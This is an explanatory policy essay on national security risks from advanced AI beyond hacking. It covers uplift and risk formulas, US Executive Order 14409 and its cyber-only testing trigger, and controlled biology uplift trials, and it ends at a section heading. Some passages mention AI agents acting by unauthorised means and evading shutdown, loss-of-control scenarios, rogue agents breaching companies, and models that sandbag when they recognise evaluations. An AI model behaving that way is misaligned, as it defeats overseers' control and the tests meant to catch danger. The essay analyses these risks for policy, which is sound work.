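# National security risks from advanced AI beyond cyber attacks, and how to assess them

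## Threat, capability, uplift and risk: the basic terms

National security risks from advanced AI are the ways very capable AI systems could help people seriously harm a state and its population, or could do such harm with nobody directing them. The most familiar risk is hacking, which has been the main focus of US policy on dangerous models since spring 2026. Other risks involve physical weapons, the pace of military research, crises between armed states, and AI systems that escape human control.

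Much of the debate about weapons concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons infect them or use toxins that living things produce. Nuclear weapons do their damage through a nuclear explosion, whereas radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without one. The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these as particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. A model may therefore lose the label within a year as better ones appear.

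### Capability, intent, baseline and harm

People arguing about these risks often conflate what a model can do, what an actor wants, what that actor could already do without AI, and the harm that would follow.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone competent tries to get the best out of it, such as answering questions about laboratory technique or writing attack software. A capability does not cause harm by itself. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, explains that public harm usually takes a whole chain of tasks. The model helps with some of them, and the rest may need equipment, materials or a means of distribution. Testing also gives one-sided evidence about capability. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes the machine-learning professor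 David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

A threat is an actor with both the intention to cause harm and some ability to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for US policymakers, uses the word this way, to cover who acts and why. A toxicologist who has every relevant skill but no wish to hurt anyone is not a threat. Security analysts also speak of an actor's "capabilities", which can be confused with the model's, so it helps to use "capability" for the model and "ability" for the actor.

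The baseline is what the actor could do without advanced AI, using textbooks, search engines, hired help and older software. The consequence is the harm that results if the actor succeeds, including deaths, destruction, economic loss and any further effects of these.

Many developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say extra precautions are due. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such thresholds track only a source of risk and often leave out how attackers behave, whom they would target and by what route. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to add information to the thresholds. They are still useful, because a developer can test its own model far more easily than it can count the people who would misuse it.

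### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of succeeding at a harmful task when it has the AI, compared with the same actor using everything else available. Suppose a small group has a 2% chance of completing a weapon without a model and a 4% chance with one. The absolute uplift is the difference, 2 percentage points, and the relative uplift is the ratio, 2. Saying that the model doubles the group's chances and saying that the group still fails 96 times in 100 are both accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

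A rise from 40% to 42% has the same absolute uplift as the rise from 2% to 4%, but a ratio of only 1.05 instead of 2. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% also has a ratio of 2, but it adds one success in ten thousand attempts, compared with two in every hundred for the group in the example. Anyone estimating harm therefore needs either the absolute uplift or both the ratio and the baseline. The ratio is undefined for an actor who had no chance of success before, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

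Controlled trials estimate uplift by giving a model to one group of people and withholding it from a comparable group. They don't determine how much uplift is too much. Amazon's CBRN threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, with no number given for "material".

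"Everything else available" can also be read with or without existing AI models. NIST advises developers to count them among the tools an attacker already has, while Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. If a capable model is already in free circulation, a new one of similar skill adds almost nothing on NIST's comparison, but the two together may add a great deal on the other. NIST's baseline suits a decision about one release, and the no-AI baseline suits the question of how AI as a whole has changed the danger. If governments use only NIST's baseline, every model in a series can pass because it is only slightly better than the last, even as the total uplift grows.

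### Pathways, bottlenecks and the risk formula

A pathway is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a given harm. Its bottleneck is the step that most limits success, such as obtaining materials, gaining hands-on skill or testing. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from open literature alone. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. A model that explained the basic physics would not remove the bottleneck for people like them.

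Suppose a pathway has three steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance of success is the product of the three, or 2%. If a model makes the middle step certain, the overall chance rises to 4%. Relative uplift is the same for the step and the pathway, since both chances double, but absolute uplift is 50 percentage points for the step and only 2 for the pathway. A trial of the middle step alone could therefore accurately show a large effect but provide little information about the chance of a finished weapon. Because of the 5% step, the overall chance could not exceed 5% even if a model made the other two steps certain.

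(Definitions vary. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work on cyberattacks Murray and colleagues describe, count as a bottleneck any step that takes at least a tenth of the attack's total resources. A pathway can have several on that definition.)

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity; Bengio and colleagues and NIST agree on that much. To work it out, an assessor takes each actor and each pathway, multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds and by the consequence, and adds up the results:

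R = Σ (A × S × C)

Here A is the chance of an attempt, S the chance of success given an attempt, and C the consequence. The sign Σ means "add up over every pairing of actor and pathway". AI's contribution is the sum with AI minus the sum without it:

ΔR = R(with AI) − R(without AI)

For a single actor and pathway, with the consequence unchanged, the difference splits into two parts. Writing 0 for "without AI" and 1 for "with AI":

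ΔR = C × [A₀ × (S₁ − S₀) + (A₁ − A₀) × S₁]

The first part is absolute uplift, applied to attempts that would have happened anyway. The second comes from attempts that would not have happened otherwise, for instance when a model persuades a hesitant person that the project is feasible. Uplift trials measure changes in S. Nobody can measure A in a laboratory, so even an excellent trial leaves part of AI's contribution unknown.

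Murray and colleagues use a similar formula, but replace the chance of an attempt with the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year, which suits crimes that people commit repeatedly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study on hacking, gives the total as expected economic damage per year. The Federation of American Scientists splits risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Vulnerability, meaning how exposed a society or system is, affects the formula mostly through S. Defences do too. For example, tighter control of dangerous materials lowers S whatever the model can do.

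### Four kinds of actor

An AI model might answer laboratory questions like a specialist, write good software and work unattended for hours. Its importance for national security depends heavily on who has it.

AI mainly helps a lone individual learn. Someone with an undergraduate science degree and no colleagues to ask might get past steps that require knowledge, where they once had almost no chance of success. They would still have to find materials and premises and do the work by hand.

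An organised group may already have all of those. Rescorla notes that non-state groups have produced and used the nerve agent sarin. A group might have money, a workshop and two chemists but keep failing at one stage. If the model can tell them what is going wrong at that bottleneck, a modest amount of advice can produce more uplift than months of tuition would give the individual.

A state with an established weapons programme has little need for a model to teach it, because it has its own specialists and controls laboratories and materials. The model would be more useful for writing software and carrying out tasks unsupervised. If thousands of engineers used it, it could shorten the time a weapon takes to develop. States also differ in their resources. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced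 state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

The AI system may also be the actor. Suppose a company runs the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks through other software, and gives it passwords to the company's network. The agent might pursue its task by means nobody authorised and evade attempts to stop it. Its access and its propensity to act against human intentions matter here, not what it could teach a human. Bengio and colleagues call this propensity misalignment, and it takes the place of intent in the formula. They reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Murray and colleagues observe that these scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense. Without the AI there is no actor, so the "without" term is zero and the whole risk counts as AI's contribution.

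Developers are often vague about which actor they have in mind. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of CBRN and cyber attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies as of April 2026. Amazon wrote of "a non-subject matter expert" in CBRN. Magic, a smaller developer, was far more specific about hacking, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. Zhang proposes that every evaluation should specify six attributes of the attacker in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal is sensible, since a result for undergraduates with a weekend can't be applied to a funded team with a year.

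### Open weights and safeguards

A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model remotely. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. Researchers value that freedom, but it also means the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, correct it or withdraw it. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that the most capable models were all closed. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind.

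Safeguards are measures to stop people misusing a model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (separate programs that detect and block harmful exchanges), monitor accounts and limit who gets access. Most of these safeguards depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Once the model's weights are public, a determined user can run it without the classifiers or monitoring and train it to stop refusing.

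This is why evaluators test models with their safeguards reduced or removed, though the practice can look reckless. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with some or all safeguards removed. The aim is to understand the models' "unmitigated capabilities", according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

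A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero whether or not it could answer them. Evaluators can find out whether it could by removing the refusals. This also shows what an attacker would have if someone stole the weights or the safeguards failed, and NIST considers safeguards often brittle and hard to evaluate under real conditions. But the score without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer can get from a well-guarded commercial product. NIST therefore suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most.

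### Whose national security

Most of the documents these terms come from are American. NIST and CAISI belong to the US government, and the Federation of American Scientists addresses US policymakers. The main exception is the report by Bengio and colleagues, which draws on more than 100 experts and 30 countries. The American viewpoint affects what counts as a danger. NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to give officials a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition", which concerns rivals as much as safety. Rescorla points out that Chinese laboratories make the most capable open-weight models, and that American and European users may find it hard to trust them in national security work. Chinese officials could have the same concern about American models.

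The formula cannot settle this, because someone has to decide whose losses to include in C. If a model halved the time American engineers needed to field a new missile, assessors in Washington would probably see a gain, while assessors in Moscow or Beijing would see a threat. A contagious biological weapon is different because the disease could cross borders, and each of those governments would have to include deaths among its own people.

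## Should government testing look beyond cyber?

### From Mythos to the executive order

US policy on dangerous AI models came to centre on hacking because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company said it could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave early access to companies that control important software. Some of them, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used it to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers could exploit them. But *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that major companies with early access also warned that the model could undermine the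 security of critical infrastructure. The US administration, which had come to office wary of regulating AI, began to consider controls.

Officials and industry then argued about how long the government should have with a new model. A draft order in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set a limit of 30 days and made participation voluntary.

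Less than two weeks later, the administration used compulsion anyway, banning access to Mythos worldwide and barring OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public for fear of similar cyber risks. It had lifted both restrictions by the end of June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say the government acted against Mythos because of a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common across many openly available models. If Anthropic was right, the ban removed only one of many sources of the danger.

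### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the part that concerns new models. It gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

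The scheme starts with a classified benchmark that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision after consultation, but the wording is slightly ambiguous about whether the director decides where the threshold lies or which models have passed it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the director decides which models have passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director decides both, and objects that nobody outside could then catch the NSA's errors.

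Developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, they can also volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The government's access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one.

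Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part and still release its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the gaps that could result: major developers might refuse to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

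### What has happened since August

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for its AI framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework tests hacking capabilities and arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the framework would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

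The secrecy soon drew a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was less concerned, arguing that there is little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's practical use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. He may be right about hacking tools, which the government might want for itself. But his argument makes the choice of what to test for more important, because a head start on hacking gives the government no warning about other risks.

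Other parts of the administration have since moved beyond cyber. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. In the voluntary one-page agreement, they promised internal controls in areas "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also promised external audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board.

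A new interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first met on 15 October. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study covers three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). (Dual-use technology has both civilian and harmful or military uses.) David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027. The task force's reported charter also includes threats to the water supply, the costs of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, according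 to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Technical work has also widened a little. On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISSI.

None of this changed the executive order. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes that the official account of the task force's first meeting mentions no new laws or rules. The government has promises and studies that cover biology and chemistry, but the only trigger it has written into an executive order is still based on hacking.

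### Which dangers other lists include

Governments and companies had been listing the dangers of advanced AI for years before Mythos, and most of their lists are broader than the one in the order.

In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI assigned tests of frontier models to several agencies, with the Department of Energy responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks. A month later, the Commerce Department's testing centre set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate such work across government. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

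Outside Washington, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's law SB 53 (September 2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) is non-binding official guidance. The comparison also includes three companies' own policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

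| List | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Conventional military | AI beyond control, or automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| TRAINS Taskforce (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explosives only | No |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
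| White House Accord (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hacking or unintended access by models |
| Task force's risk study (October 2026) | Yes | Biosecurity only | No | "Dual-use applications" | "Model control" |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | No | Evading control |
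| China's Framework 2.0 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Nuclear only | Missiles | Loss of control |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Yes | Yes | Studied, with no threshold | No | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic (version 3, 2026) | No threshold | Yes | No | No | Sabotage and automated research |
| Google DeepMind (version 3, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Both |

A "yes" is more binding in some rows than in others. Companies can be fined under SB 53, whereas a mention in the Chinese framework obliges no one to test anything. The EU and Google DeepMind also list harmful manipulation of people, which has no column in this table.

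Only the TRAINS Taskforce explicitly names conventional military capability. China's framework comes close by including missiles in its list of weapons, and the Action Plan names explosives. One likely reason so few mention this capability is that governments want it for themselves. Three days after signing the order, the president issued a memorandum on accelerating the use of AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. CAISI may already test for some military risks. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* says its access to new models is intended to find threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse".

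AI companies have been dropping nuclear and radiological risk from their testing thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic used to have thresholds for all four CBRN categories. OpenAI's 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological risk to a category for further research, and Anthropic's 2026 revision kept only chemical and biological weapons. The accord and the task force's study don't mention nuclear or radiological risk either. A company has some reason to leave it out, since fissile material is hard to get and much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. Those are reasons for a government with nuclear weapons laboratories to do the testing, but Order 14409 does not mention the Department of Energy.

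(Anthropic, whose model started the whole episode, has no formal threshold for hacking. A short list does not always show what a company worries about.)

### The argument for a wider scope

In the comments that Rosen and O'Brien collected, Theo Bearman of IAPS calls the focus on cyber "understandable" but expects future models to have advanced capabilities in other fields that bear on national security. He wants officials to consider CBRN capabilities and "autonomous R&D acceleration" (AI that speeds up research with little human help) when they decide which models to cover. Otherwise, he warns, the government may not see other risks "before they materialize".

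The reasoning depends on three premises:

1. The order's trigger decides which models the government sees before release.
2. The trigger measures only cyber capability.
3. A model can be dangerous in another field without setting off the trigger.

If all three hold, a dangerous model could reach the public before any official had examined it. Recommending a wider trigger also means assuming, as Bearman does not state, that the benefits of examining models early would outweigh the drawbacks.

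The trigger decides what the NSA, the Treasury and CISA see when they act under the order, but CAISI has separate voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic that don't depend on any threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes CAISI's core work as evaluating cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, so officials can already look at some of what the order omits. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. When the companies signed in May, it was unclear how the agreements would fit with a review ordered by the White House. The remaining gaps are probably nuclear and radiological weapons, conventional arms and autonomous research.

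The order's text clearly shows that the trigger measures only cyber. The benchmark is classified, so officials might have added a few chemistry questions, but the order doesn't instruct them to.

Bearman's colleague Joe O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. The order counts its 30 days from a point that a developer never reaches if it keeps a model to itself. *After Mythos*, an IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino written before the order, raised the same concern about CAISSI's agreements, which appeared to cover only models meant for the public. Adding biology to the trigger would not close this gap. For autonomous research, the gap may be the bigger problem, because a model that can do such research would be most useful in a company's own laboratory.

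Whether an early look at a model helps depends on the field. Officials who learn of a hacking capability can have software repaired within weeks. Defences against disease take far longer to build, so 30 days' warning would help little with building them. But it could be enough time to check whether the model's safeguards work and to ask the developer to fix them before release.

### Can hacking ability stand in for other dangers?

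A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the narrow trigger doesn't matter. Models that are good at one difficult thing tend to be good at others, because the same large training runs produce all of these abilities. A model that can find flaws no human had noticed will probably also be strong in chemistry, biology and engineering. In that case, a cyber test is an easy way to detect general ability, and it flags most frontier models whatever they might be used for.

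Coding and hacking are unusually easy to score, since a program either runs or fails. Developers also train their leading models heavily on software, so a general-purpose model near the frontier is unlikely to be excellent at virology but poor at coding. The cyber trigger may therefore miss very little among the flagship models of the five large American companies.

But even if cyber and biological abilities are strongly correlated, a cyber threshold can miss models that pose a biological danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a single general ability, scored from 0 to 100, drives both. A model becomes useful to someone making a biological weapon at 60 and passes the cyber threshold at 70. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, yet the cyber threshold misses every model between 60 and 70. If the threshold were 50, it would miss none of them, but it would also flag models between 50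 and 60 that pose no biological danger. Whether cyber can stand in for biology therefore depends on where the thresholds lie, and the order's threshold is secret.

Company decisions so far suggest that cyber risks won't always be the first to raise serious concern, and that biological risks can come earlier. In May 2025, about eleven months before Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its CBRN threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both decisions were precautions and don't prove that either model was dangerous, and a company's biology threshold is not on the same scale as its hacking threshold.

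The gap might not last long. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months, so a leading developer whose model falls just short of the cyber threshold might cross that threshold with its next model. But the earlier model would stay in use, and nobody could recall it if its weights were open.

Training also shapes what a model is good at. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that hacking ability emerged as companies trained models to be software engineers. They expect training for biological research, a top goal of the leading AI labs, to produce models that can help design biological and chemical weapons. A company could train a scientific model heavily on laboratory work and lightly on code. It could also deliberately weaken a model's hacking skills before release, which would lower its cyber score without reducing its knowledge of chemistry.

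Specialised biology models are the clearest counterexample. They are trained on genetic or protein data, and many can't hold a conversation or write software. Stanford researchers have used AI-assisted design to engineer phages, viruses that infect bacteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' announcement of its fellows. Such work could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. A model built for it would score zero on a hacking benchmark, however good it became at biology, because it doesn't do the tasks being tested.

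These models show that danger can arise below the cyber threshold, but they are an awkward basis for widening this order. Many come from universities that publish openly and have no plans for a trusted-partner release. Even with a design from one of these models, most of the steps to a working weapon would remain. A government worried about specialised models would need a way to identify them and persuade their makers to take part, and adding domains to the order would provide neither. Foreign open-weight models present much the same problem, since their developers have little reason to volunteer for a test run by the NSA.

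The best reply to the sceptic is that, although the correlation between abilities helps officials pick the right models, someone still has to test those models for risks beyond cyber. Suppose the cyber trigger did catch every dangerous model. The order then provides for up to 30 days of government access and a choice of partners, with the stated purpose of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The agencies in charge are experts in money, signals and networks. They could have a model that gives excellent advice on nerve agents for a month and never test it on chemistry.

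Officials could therefore keep the cyber threshold as the main trigger for testing and have other agencies test any model that meets it for biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities. This would be simpler than creating a new trigger for every danger. Specialised models would need to be selected for testing in another way, but I expect this reform to close most of the testing gap for the large American companies' general-purpose models.

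### Evidence, evaluators and overreach

The remaining objections are about priorities and power, and they apply even if the cyber trigger misses dangerous models.

Cyber harm is the best demonstrated of the national security risks from advanced AI. Companies have used Mythos to find real flaws in software, and AI agents broke into real companies this summer. Even Sacks, who dismisses most warnings about AI as hypotheticals from "doomers", conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". There has been no comparable incident involving an AI-assisted biological or nuclear weapon, so an agency with limited money should arguably spend it on testing for cyber risks.

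I think this is a good argument for spending most of the money on cyber, but not all of it, because testing is one of the main ways to find out whether the other harms are real. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials attend to what they happen to hear about and neglect what developers conceal. A government can also learn from many small break-ins, but it can't sensibly wait for the first engineered epidemic before testing for that risk.

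The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the government nor outside testing organisations are ready to evaluate models at scale before release. Bearman himself says that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. A single team examining five domains in turn within 30 days would have six days for each, and the cyber work would suffer.

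Still, testing in other domains draws on different experts. Having a virologist question a model for a month doesn't take a hacker off more urgent work, so the domains can be tested at the same time if someone pays for it. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what it gets now. They would also extend its testing to loss of control, the automation of AI research and the effectiveness of safeguards. Without that kind of money, a broad mandate could be worse than a narrow one, because officials might ask a few shallow questions in each field and let a developer announce that the government had tested its model for everything.

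A short screening test would reduce the cost. Most models could complete it in a day or two, and only those that do well would go on to longer, more expensive testing. But a screen only helps if it is sensitive enough, and a model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform. Rosen and Covino report that models increasingly show awareness of being evaluated.

Testing more domains also risks overreach, because each one gives officials another reason to delay a product. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for oversight like the Food and Drug Administration's, under which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that such licensing would stifle American companies competing with China. They also suspect, given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the government, that passing an arbitrary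 review could depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

Those fears are reasonable, but restricting the government's formal policy to cyber did not prevent the June bans. Safeguards such as deadlines, published criteria, a way to contest decisions and the order's own bar on licensing limit the government's power, and they can all stay in place as tests are added. The government can learn that a model is good at chemistry without gaining any new authority to forbid its sale.

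Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue the opposite. If officials have no prepared method for judging a biological danger, they may discover one suddenly and have no response available except a crackdown. A developer that expects a crackdown may prefer not to report the danger. Routine testing under rules agreed beforehand would make both reactions less likely.

The overreach objection is strongest when the order's wording is vague. The task force's phrase "dual-use applications" could describe almost any capable model, since ordinary chemistry and engineering are dual-use. If the administration widens the order, it should list the specific dangers, as TRAINS does, and publish that list even if the test questions have to stay secret. Developers would then know what the government was testing for, and Congress could see which dangers the tests left out.

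## How uplift is measured in controlled trials

A government that tests models for biological or chemical risks has to decide which results count as evidence of uplift. Researchers gather this evidence in four main ways. They quiz the model, have experts try to get dangerous help from it, give novices computer-based tasks with and without it, or put novices in a laboratory and see what they can make. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about which biological requests models refuse, ranks the evidence in much the same order. Each method covers more of what uplift means (a person, a real task, and a comparable person without the AI) than the one before it, and costs much more.

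### Quizzes and red teams

Tests of the model alone are cheap enough to repeat on every release. The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known example from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. These scores are strong evidence of capability but not of uplift, because nobody used the answers to do anything. Chemistry benchmarks such as DualChem have the same limitation. A very low score is more useful, since a model that fails such questions when performing at its best is unlikely to teach users much.

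Some tests require working products instead of answers. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three computer tasks that need both biology and software skills, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. They also ran one model's scripts on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. An actor who can get such a robot may therefore be able to use it and a model in place of hands-on laboratory skill at some steps. But comparing an AI with an expert doesn't measure how much better a given person does with the AI than without it.

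In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that being handed the information is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He may well be right. Red-teaming can prove that a model gives dangerous answers, but it can't settle this disagreement, because nobody attempts the same task without the chatbot. Experts also know which questions to ask and which answers to believe, while novices often don't.

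RAND, an American research institute, ran an early study with a control group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 small groups plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating this as conclusive. RAND itself acknowledged that the method is sensitive to the individuals involved, as the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* points out. With so few groups, one gifted team can move the average. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so the study now matters mainly for showing that a red-team exercise could have a control group.

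### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial to include hands-on work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

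The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

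The five tasks were pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the researchers used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks unconnected. The preregistered primary endpoint was completing the three middle tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

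AI users had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but excluding dropouts weakens the protection against bias that randomisation gives. AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA. They requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong reagents.

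Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered endpoint.

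### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

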